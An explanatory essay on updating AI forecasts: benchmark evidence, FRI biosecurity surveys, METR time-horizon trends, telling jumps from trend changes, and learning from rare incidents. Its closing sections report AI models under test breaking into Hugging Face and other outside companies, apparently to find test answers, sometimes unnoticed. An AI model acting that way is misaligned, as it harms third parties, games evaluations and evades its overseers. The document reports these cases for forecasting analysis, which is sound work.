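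So the forecaster has to estimate how probable the second score was given the first. If that probability is 0.9 when progress is fast and 0.6 when it is slow, the second score multiplies her odds of fast progress by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and she should go from 81% to 87%.

| Added ratio of the second score | Belief after both, from 30% |
|---|---|
| 1 (it repeats the first) | 81% |
| 1.5 | 87% |
| 3 | 93% |
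| 10 (fully independent) | 98% |

A forecast of 87% leaves a 13% chance of being wrong, about six times the 2% left by a forecast of 98%. A forecast of 98% implies odds of more than 40 to 1.

A correlated benchmark can still be very informative if it disagrees with the first. With the same figures, a poor second score had a probability of 0.1 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow. That is a ratio of one quarter, and it would send the forecaster from 81% down to 52%. When a company publishes five excellent scores on similar tests, then, the fourth and fifth deserve little weight, and a mediocre score on a sixth deserves a lot. (Companies know this as well, and may leave the sixth out.)

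The same goes for news stories based on the same announcement, and for experts who have all read the same thread. A different kind of test is more informative. Revenue, for instance, depends on whether customers find the models useful enough to pay for, and in 2025 forecasters learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the benchmarks.

### From the benchmark to the outcome

Most people care about a benchmark only as evidence about something else. An official might want to know, for example, whether more people will be able to build a biological weapon, and a test of virology knowledge bears on that only indirectly, through a chain of other factors.

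Take a made-up case with a single link. The official thinks there is a 20% chance that current models can really help an amateur in a laboratory. She puts the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic at 1.5% if they can and 0.2% if they can't. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.46%

An impressive test result with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises her probability for the ability from 20% to 60% and her estimate of the risk to 0.98%. The odds on the ability rise sixfold, but the risk only about doubles. More links between the test result and the risk would usually weaken the effect further.

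Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a fuller chain for attacks by lone individuals. He estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them the authorities would stop, how many would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning the attack, he thinks the yearly probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so the low end is the same as his central estimate without AI help. Forecasters can use the model to see which stage a test result affects, though it won't settle how worried they should be. For example, a high score on written virology questions is some evidence of skill, but not of how many people want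 to start an epidemic.

### Updates written in advance

A conditional forecast states in advance how probable one event would be if another happened. For example, a forecaster might put a risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model passes a particular test. This lets her work out the update calmly before the news arrives, and lets other people check afterwards whether she kept to it.

The difficulty is choosing the events. From 2022 to 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts useful for decisions, tried interviewing people about what would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named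 events that would shift that number a good deal and that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events showing the factor by which each one changes the probability of the next. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's belief on average, allowing for how likely each answer is. A simple version uses the average size of the change. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster at 2%. An event with a 10% chance of happening would raise her estimate to 8% if it happened and lower it to 1.3% if it didn't, so the average change is 1.2 percentage points. Another event would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Its average change is less than 0.1 points, so she should spend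 her time watching for the first event instead.

Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions alongside the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. By the researchers' measure, even knowing the answer would remove only about 6% of the raters' uncertainty about extinction, so a single event is unlikely to settle the matter.

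There were only eight raters, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. They were also all fairly skeptical about AI risk, so the ranking may not suit someone who is worried about it. The measure depends on what people said would change their minds, and nobody will know whether it does until the questions resolve.

### The virology test that models passed early

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*,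 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 questions about practical laboratory problems.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

An expert who had given both median answers was now committed to about 1.5%, five times her earlier figure. She couldn't reply that 0.3% had already allowed for the possibility. It had, but by the rule that expected future belief must equal present belief, 0.3% can be an average of 1.5% and some lower number only if she gave the event a chance of at most 20%. If she gave it 10%, her risk without the event must have been about 0.17%. (These are group medians, so the arithmetic need not hold for any actual respondent.)

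She might have had good reasons to stop short of 1.5%, such as other news of measures that lower the risk. In a related scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Someone who saw both measures coming into force could reasonably have kept their forecast low.

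The other reason is that when the experts imagined a model passing the test, many may have pictured a system of the 2030s that was good at everything. The model that passed was o3, five years early, and they could try it for themselves. Its passing is evidence about the danger, but it may also show that the test was easier than it looked. This argument is legitimate, but anyone who dislikes the answer can also use it, so a forecaster who makes it should say what observation would prove it wrong.

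A later FRI survey suggests that experts did not settle at 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 77 superforecasters and experts gave after the o3 result was public. Their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels were not the same, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke a commitment. Still, one would expect a higher number if the first panel's conditional answers had described how the field would react.

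Forecasters in that second survey had better evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the making of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

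Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded. On the narrow question of whether their true success rate was 6.6% or 27%, that is overwhelming evidence for the lower figure, under which the result is more than 200,000 times as probable. But with so few successes, the data are also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate, so they don't show that the models were no help. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement across all the tasks, with a wide margin of error.

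The forecasts of an outbreak hardly changed. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change this small is defensible. The trial measured only one of several obstacles, and it tested models from mid-2025, whereas the forecast was about 2028. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can teach cell culture.

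The same panel has already said that its median forecast of the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it. The panel doesn't expect that result, since its median forecast for the AI group's success rate in 2026 is 7%.

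## Telling a one-off jump from a change of trend

Many AI forecasts extend a trend, so a surprising result can change the level from which a forecaster extends it, the growth rate she assumes, or neither. For example, a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose the best model's time horizon has been doubling every six months. It was 2 hours six months ago, so she expects 4 hours now, but a new model reaches 8 hours.

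The extra 4 hours may be noise that arose because the model happened to suit the tasks in the test. They may be a lasting jump in level, after which progress continues at the old speed. Or growth may have sped up to one doubling every three months, since there were two in six months.

| Reading of the result | True horizon now | Doubling time | Forecast two years out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 hours | 6 months | 64 hours |
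| Jump in level | 8 hours | 6 months | 128 hours |
| Faster growth | 8 hours | 3 months | 2,048 hours |

A forecast of 64 hours is less than two weeks of one person's work, and 2,048 hours is about a year. A forecaster who mistakes noise for a jump doubles her forecast at every horizon, while mistaking a jump for faster growth multiplies it by 16 at two years and by more after that.

The forecast also depends on when growth changed. If it sped up a year ago, when the horizon was 1 hour, doubling every four months would have been enough to reach 8 hours, and the two-year forecast would be 512 hours. But then the best model six months ago should have reached about 2.8 hours instead of 2, so older measurements are worth rechecking.

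She can also assign a probability to each of the three readings. If she gives 60% to noise, 30% to a jump and 10% to faster growth, her median forecast is 64 hours but her mean is 282, and almost three-quarters of that mean comes from faster growth, the reading she considers least likely. Publishing the three probabilities is better than publishing either number.

### The learning rate

A simple rule covers the level:

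new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

A learning rate of 0 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a rate of 1 replaces it with the observed value. For time horizons, it makes sense to apply the rule on a logarithmic scale, which counts in doublings. A result of 8 hours is one doubling above a forecast of 4 hours, so a learning rate of 0.3 gives an updated forecast of 4 × 2^0.3 = 4.9 hours, and a rate of 0.8 gives 4 × 2^0.8 = 7.0 hours.

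Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a change in the doubling rate appears as a bend. Measurement errors are also closer to symmetrical. For example, METR (2026), a research nonprofit, estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from 170 to 729. In minutes, the upper end is almost three times as far from the estimate as the lower end, but both differ from it by about a factor of two.

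Any fixed learning rate is a compromise between adjusting quickly to a real change and ignoring noise. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20 after a court case, with daily noise of about $1. With a rate of 0.3, a trader's estimate typically reaches only $13 on the first day after the jump and $16.57 on the third. With a rate of 0.8, it typically reaches $18 on the first day, but when the average price is stable her typical error is 82 cents instead of 42, because her estimate follows the noise more closely.

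Nassar and colleagues (2010) proposed a learning rate that changes with each surprise. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives a version of it:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Ω is the probability that the process has changed since the last observation. τ, the relative uncertainty of the old estimate, is the share of her uncertainty about the next observation that comes from not knowing the true level. If she is certain the process has changed, Ω is 1 and she should adopt the new observation as her estimate. If she is certain it hasn't, the rate is τ, which is small when she has many earlier readings. *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* notes that in simple tasks this shortcut can perform about as well as the full Bayesian calculation with much less computation.

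Ω comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose measurement noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, about what METR's error range for GPT-5 implies, and the forecaster's estimate of the level has a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling. Then τ = 0.25²/(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.2. Before seeing the result, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the process has changed. If it has, she considers every point on the logarithmic scale from 15 minutes to 64 hours equally likely.

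| Observed, against a forecast of 4 hours | Ω | Learning rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9% | 0.27 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 hours | 52% | 0.62 | 7.9 hours |
| 16 hours | 92% | 0.94 | 14.7 hours |

This forecaster treats a result at twice her forecast as ordinary noise, but abandons her old estimate almost entirely after a result at four times her forecast. Between the two, her new estimate depends heavily on the 10% she started with. If she had started with 2%, the 12-hour result would give an Ω of 17% and an estimate of 5.8 hours.

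The formula updates only the level. To revise the speed, the forecaster needs a second, smaller learning rate, because a single result is weak evidence about speed. The trend was two doublings a year, and the 8-hour result taken at face value suggests four. With a rate of 0.1, she would raise her estimate to 2.2 doublings a year. Together with a rate of 0.3 for the level, this raises her two-year forecast from 64 hours to 104.

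### How well people detect a change

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied whether people take noise and the chance of change into account. In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw red and blue balls. The computer started with a mostly red bin and, before each draw, might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix in each bin, and estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

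In one illustration, 60% of the balls in the red bin are red, 60% of those in the blue bin are blue, and the chance of a switch from the red bin to the blue bin is 2% per draw. The probability that a switch has happened is 3% if the first ball is blue and 13% if the first three are. If instead 90% of the balls in each bin match its color and the chance of a switch is 20%, one blue ball raises that probability to 69%. Someone who answers 30% after the first blue ball in both cases overreacts tenfold in the stable, noisy system and underreacts in the unstable, precise one, giving less than half the correct probability.

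In three experiments, Massey and Wu found that people overreacted most when change was rare and the signals were noisy, and underreacted most when change was common and the signals were precise. The signals were balls, and in one experiment people predicted the next ball instead of stating a probability. People attended mainly to the balls they saw and too little to the system that produced them. The hypothesis that people neglect the system concerns relative errors, so it would also hold if they overreacted in every system, but more in some than in others.

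Massey and Wu review earlier experiments in which people did respond to changes in how informative the evidence was, but not enough. *Catecholaminergic Regulation* reports that Nassar's rule matches key features of how people perform when they predict a number whose average sometimes changes. This suggests that people do learn faster after a large surprise.

Massey and Wu also give two business examples, but caution against reading too much into them. In the late 1980s, Xerox moved substantial resources into X-ray chipmaking because Japanese manufacturers were doing so, but the expected shift in the industry never came. A decade earlier, Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its dominance of the American bicycle market as a result.

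A single AI test result is a noisy signal. The experiments suggest that forecasters will overreact to each result if AI progress rarely changes speed. If it changes speed often, they could overreact or underreact. The history of the trend is the best guide to how often it changes speed.

### METR's time-horizon trend

METR gives AI models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on most of them, then fits a curve relating the length of a task to a model's chance of success. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it revised the test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228.

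| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over two years at the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 13-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 48-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 300-fold |

The new figure from 2019 uses old estimates for the earliest models. Growth since 2023 looks faster than the long-run average, and growth since 2024 looks faster still. But the periods overlap, and choosing a starting date after seeing the data makes it easy to exaggerate a change of trend. The error margins also matter, because the horizon grows 23-fold in two years if it doubles every 161 days and 113-fold if it doubles every 107 days.

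The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because the tasks changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster who treated the shorter doubling time as news about the models would have been responding mainly to a change in how they were measured.

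Other errors affect the estimated time horizons more than how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

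Equal steps on the logarithmic scale do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend still holds, because when Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's series.

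### GPT-5 as a supposed slowdown

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gave a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for the company's o3 in April. One commenter cited GPT-5's horizon at 80% success, only 25 minutes, as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which growth keeps accelerating. The scenario's curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025.

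That was a reasonable argument against the scenario, but GPT-5 was not a slowdown relative to the long-run trend. The step from o3 to GPT-5 took nearly four months and implies a doubling about every 200 days, close to METR's average since 2019. At the faster pace since 2024, a doubling every 109 days on the old tasks, GPT-5 should have reached a little over 3 hours. METR's error range for GPT-5, 68 to 281 minutes, includes what both trends predicted, so the result was only weak evidence for one over the other. On the revised tasks, the step between the same two models implies a doubling about every 140 days.

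Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt thought the data also fit a one-time jump when o3 appeared, with growth afterward closer to the old rate. He expected doublings about every 170 days over the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

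Progress in 2025 was faster than average, but Greenblatt had thought a much larger acceleration quite plausible, and it did not happen. Lowering his probability from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of about one half, which is moderate for most of a year's evidence. The same update would have been harder to defend as a response to GPT-5 alone because, as a reader objected, OpenAI might have aimed for a cheap model instead of the strongest it could build. In a reply published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt said that most of the update did not come from GPT-5, which had only prompted him to write it up.

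GPT-5's name also raised expectations. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* how far GPT-3 surpassed GPT-2, and GPT-4 surpassed GPT-3. But much of the progress after GPT-4 had come in smaller steps under other names, so GPT-5 was bound to look like a smaller leap over the model just before it.

### The acceleration of 2024

The best evidence of a trend break comes from combining many tests. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which does this, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. Both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers during training.

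Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions over the following six months, then repeated the test with later dates. On three measures (the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the change of 2024 seems to have been both a jump and a change of trend.

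On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change in trend could be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

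Epoch AI could not determine the new growth rate, because several curves that bend upward also predicted well. These curves nearly match in the past but can differ enormously two years from now, and one of them, the hyperbolic curve, reaches infinity on a finite date. *General capability* also compares the index to IQ, where modeling assumptions determine the size of a point, so "twice as fast" in points need not mean twice as much progress in any other sense. The agreement with METR's horizons helps, though both measures depend heavily on tasks that are easy to score.

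### Saturated tests and further readings

A test can no longer measure growth well once models solve almost everything in it. By early 2026, METR's test was close to that point. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, models would take about two years to get from the bottom of that range to the top. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

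Greenblatt's forecast shows why a one-off jump is hard to tell from a change of trend. At its rate of one doubling every 170 days, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes to about 7.5 hours by February. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was well above that, but 7.5 hours is comfortably within its error range.

Cotra, who works at METR, made a larger revision. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and in March she raised this to more than 100. The long-run trend implied about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6. If she had treated the difference as a one-off jump, her forecast would have risen only to about 44 hours. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling about every 100 days, so she was also forecasting faster growth. She had evidence beyond the noisy estimate. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software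 tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Forecasters often have to wait to find out whether a surprise was a one-off jump or a change of trend. Climate scientists have the same problem. In *A sequential algorithm for testing climate regime shifts*, Rodionov (2004) observes that tests for lasting shifts work worst at the end of a series, and that researchers usually detect a shift long after it happens. The wait depends on the size of the change and the amount of noise. The table shows the typical likelihood ratio in favor of the true hypothesis, assuming one new reading every three months, independent noise of half a doubling and a known starting level.

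| Further readings | Jump or noise (8 hours or 4) | Faster growth or jump (doubling every 3 months or 6) | 131 days or 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 55 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,100 | 4 |
| 4 | 3,000 | over a million | 25 |

One more reading is often enough to show that a surprising result was noise. Detecting a halving of the doubling time takes two or three readings, and detecting a change as modest as the one from 196 days to 131 takes four, or about a year. If the noise is as large as the error range for Opus 4.6 implies, detecting the smaller change takes seven. Uncertainty about the starting level lengthens the wait.

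Longer tasks help forecasters tell a one-off jump from a change of trend. METR's November 2026 assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used tasks far longer than those in the old suite and included some that call for judgment. Progress continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

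A forecaster can be right about the trend on a benchmark and wrong about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, a forecaster could correct for them with a single adjustment to the forecast's level. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. A forecaster would therefore need a separate growth rate for real work, although four months is a short period for estimating one.

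The newest candidate for a trend break is at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A year of doubled progress could be a lasting change of speed or a one-off jump worth one extra year of progress. The next two years would bring four years of progress at the old rate if the change lasts, but only two if it was a one-off jump.

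When the data can't distinguish a one-off jump from a change of trend, the cause of the acceleration can help. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, which would probably continue as models improve. That favors faster growth over a jump, which a single invention would be more likely to produce. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders should still assign some probability to a jump until they have seen another year of results.

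## Learning from a single incident

Forecasters following a trend can wait a few months for more data, but after an incident people want a new estimate the same day, and the next comparable case may be years away. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The event is evidence about whether such break-ins are possible, how often they happen and how bad they can get, but it is much stronger evidence on some of these questions than on others.

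One confirmed case is enough to prove that something is possible. The July incident, for example, refuted the claim that no AI model would break into an outside company unless someone told it to. But a case proves possibility only under the conditions in which it occurred. If a model ran without the safeguards that ship with the public version, its behavior doesn't show that a customer's copy could do the same. And a forecaster who was already 95% sure that such behavior was possible can raise that estimate by at most five percentage points.

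### How often it happens

A standard model for the rate treats incidents as independent events that arrive at a constant average rate, so the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution. The forecaster doesn't know the rate, so she spreads her belief over many possible rates with a gamma distribution. Two numbers describe this belief: its mean, and how many years of observation it is worth. Bayes' rule then amounts to adding up incidents and years:

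new estimate = (prior mean × years the prior is worth + incidents seen) / (years the prior is worth + years observed)

Say her prior mean is 0.1 incidents a year, and she then watches for one year.

| What the prior is worth | Median of the prior (incidents a year) | Estimate after one incident | Estimate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years of data | 0.097 | 0.11 | 0.099 |
| 10 years | 0.069 | 0.18 | 0.091 |
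| 1 year | 0.0006 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Three people who all estimate 0.1 incidents a year should react differently to the same incident if their priors carry different weight. Someone whose prior is worth 100 years of data has in effect already counted ten incidents in a century, so an eleventh changes the estimate little. A prior worth one year of data combines a strong suspicion that incidents almost never happen (the median rate is one in about 1,700 years) with a small chance that they happen often. A single incident all but rules out the very low rates, which leaves the high ones.

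So the mean alone isn't enough to judge whether a forecaster overreacted. The strength of her prior also matters, and she can estimate it beforehand by asking herself what she would say after two incidents in two years. The three priors give 0.12, 0.25 and 0.70, and the one whose answer seems most reasonable to her is roughly as strong as her own.

Old records are fully relevant only if conditions were similar to today's. Nobody has observed AI agents on the open internet for even ten years, so a forecaster who barely changes her forecast after an incident needs to say what older experience she is relying on. She may also do better to measure experience in agent sessions rather than years, because there are far more sessions in 2026 than there were in 2024.

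### How bad it can get

Losses are heavy-tailed if the rare, enormous ones make up a large part of the total. In the simplest case, a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum is x^−α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The usual estimate of α from past losses is

α = number of losses / sum of ln(loss / minimum loss)

If 20 losses in 20 years give an estimated α of 1.5, a single loss the next year at 60 times the minimum lowers the estimate to 1.2. The estimated chance that any given loss will exceed 1,000 times the minimum then rises from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 4,100, nearly eight times as high. The estimated rate of incidents stays at one a year, with 21 losses in 21 years.

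The effect is far greater for someone who had expected thin tails. Under an exponential distribution with the same minimum and average loss as the power law, losses quickly become almost impossible as they grow larger. A loss of 60 times the minimum is more than ten billion times as probable under the power law as under the exponential. After seeing such a loss, even a forecaster who had given the power law one chance in a thousand would have to abandon the exponential.

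Heavy tails also make a record without extreme losses misleading. Most short series of heavy-tailed losses contain none, so the average so far tends to understate the expected loss. But one extreme loss can't establish the exact shape of the tail, and an error in measuring that loss would ruin the estimate. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten also objected that many distributions people call power laws are not power laws.

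### The case against learning from dramatic events

That reader was answering Scott Alexander, the blog's author, who argued in 2024 that updates should generally be small. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, he asks whether it matters if COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or in 10%. Proof that COVID-19 came from a leak should raise her forecast for the next decade from about 21% to 27.5%, while proof that it didn't should lower it to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too.

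Alexander applies the same reasoning to terrorism. Before September 2001, an analyst could have fitted past attacks to a power law, predicted an enormous one every fifty years or so, and recommended whatever protection that justified. The September 11 attack would have been consistent with that forecast. He also notes that if a tenth of people have sexually harassed someone, a community of 10,000 has about 1,000 harassers. A news story about one of them shouldn't change anyone's view of the community, because it mostly reflects somebody's choice of which community to write about.

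His most personal example is effective altruism, the charitable movement he belongs to. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud scandal, critics told the movement to denounce deceptive chief executives early, even without proof. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, they told it never to accuse a chief executive without proof. People who update as much as they can after each disaster will swing between opposite mistakes.

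Alexander's arithmetic is right, but his update is small because of the two theories he chose. Someone who trusted laboratories might have been 95% sure that leaks cause a pandemic in only 1% of decades, and given the other 5% to Alexander's higher figure of 33%. Her forecast would be 2.6%. After a proven leak, the same method would raise it to 21%, an eightfold increase. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten made this objection without the numbers. Many people had never thought about laboratory leaks, or had assumed that scientists would be more careful, and they were right to make a large update. Alexander could answer that they should have formed a better prior. That's true, but after an event people have to update from the prior they held.

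An event can also expose a mechanism that the old model left out. One reader argued that terrorists before 2001 mostly used limited violence to extract political demands, whereas the September 11 attackers wanted to kill as many people as possible, so the old record described a different kind of terrorism. Others said that attacks are not independent, because a spectacular success attracts imitators and money. A successful attack also leads to tighter security, which weakens Alexander's evidence that attacks continued at about the old rate afterward, because the rate might have risen without the added security.

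Alexander concedes much of this. He accepts large updates when an event reveals a flaw in the model or was thought to be nearly impossible, and says he would update somewhat if an unlikely event happened twice in a row. The dispute is therefore over how many dramatic events are like that. How dramatic an event is doesn't show whether it is one of them, so someone has to investigate its cause.

Bet On It's *Against Recent Events* goes further, arguing that recent events look small next to all of human history. In the gamma model, that is a prior worth centuries of observation. Such a prior is sensible for questions about war or human nature, but less so for AI agents, because nearly all of their history is recent.

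### Doctors after a bleed and householders after a flood

Two studies measured how people respond to one vivid event. The drug warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause dangerous bleeding. *Impact of Adverse Events on Prescribing Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Choudhry et al., 2006) studied 530 Ontario doctors who each had a patient suffer a major bleed while taking the drug. It compared the other patients these doctors treated in the 90 days before the bleed with those they treated in the 90 days after. The odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed, with a margin of error from no change to 38% lower.

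*Predictors of warfarin use in atrial fibrillation in the United States* (Baczek, Chen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed studies in which a median of 49% of patients took warfarin. A doctor who started at that rate and cut the odds by 21% would end at 43%.

That change is too large if the doctors were revising their estimate of the average risk of bleeding. Trials had followed thousands of patients, so one more bleed should hardly affect the estimate. A doctor might have learned something about her own patients or how well she monitored them, which would justify some caution. But Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in prescribing after a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke. Doctors who were only learning from experience should have responded to both events. Perhaps they felt more responsible for harm from a drug they had prescribed than for harm from withholding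 one.

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance across the United States. The number of policies in a flooded community rose by about 9%, then returned to its old level over roughly nine years. The increase was about a third as large in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The risk of flooding had presumably not fallen in nine years, and Gallagher found that the pattern best fits people who follow Bayes' rule but forget, or never knew about, earlier floods. Because their prior rests on only a few years of experience, each flood sharply raises their estimate of the risk, and each dry year lowers it again.

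Only an independent estimate of the flood risk could show which error these householders made, because the insurance figures fit two explanations. They may have bought the right amount of cover just after the flood, which would mean they were underinsured before it and again nine years later. Or the earlier level may have been right, and the flood scared them into buying too much.

### The AI incidents of 2026

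Fortune (2026) reported that the models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that models it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

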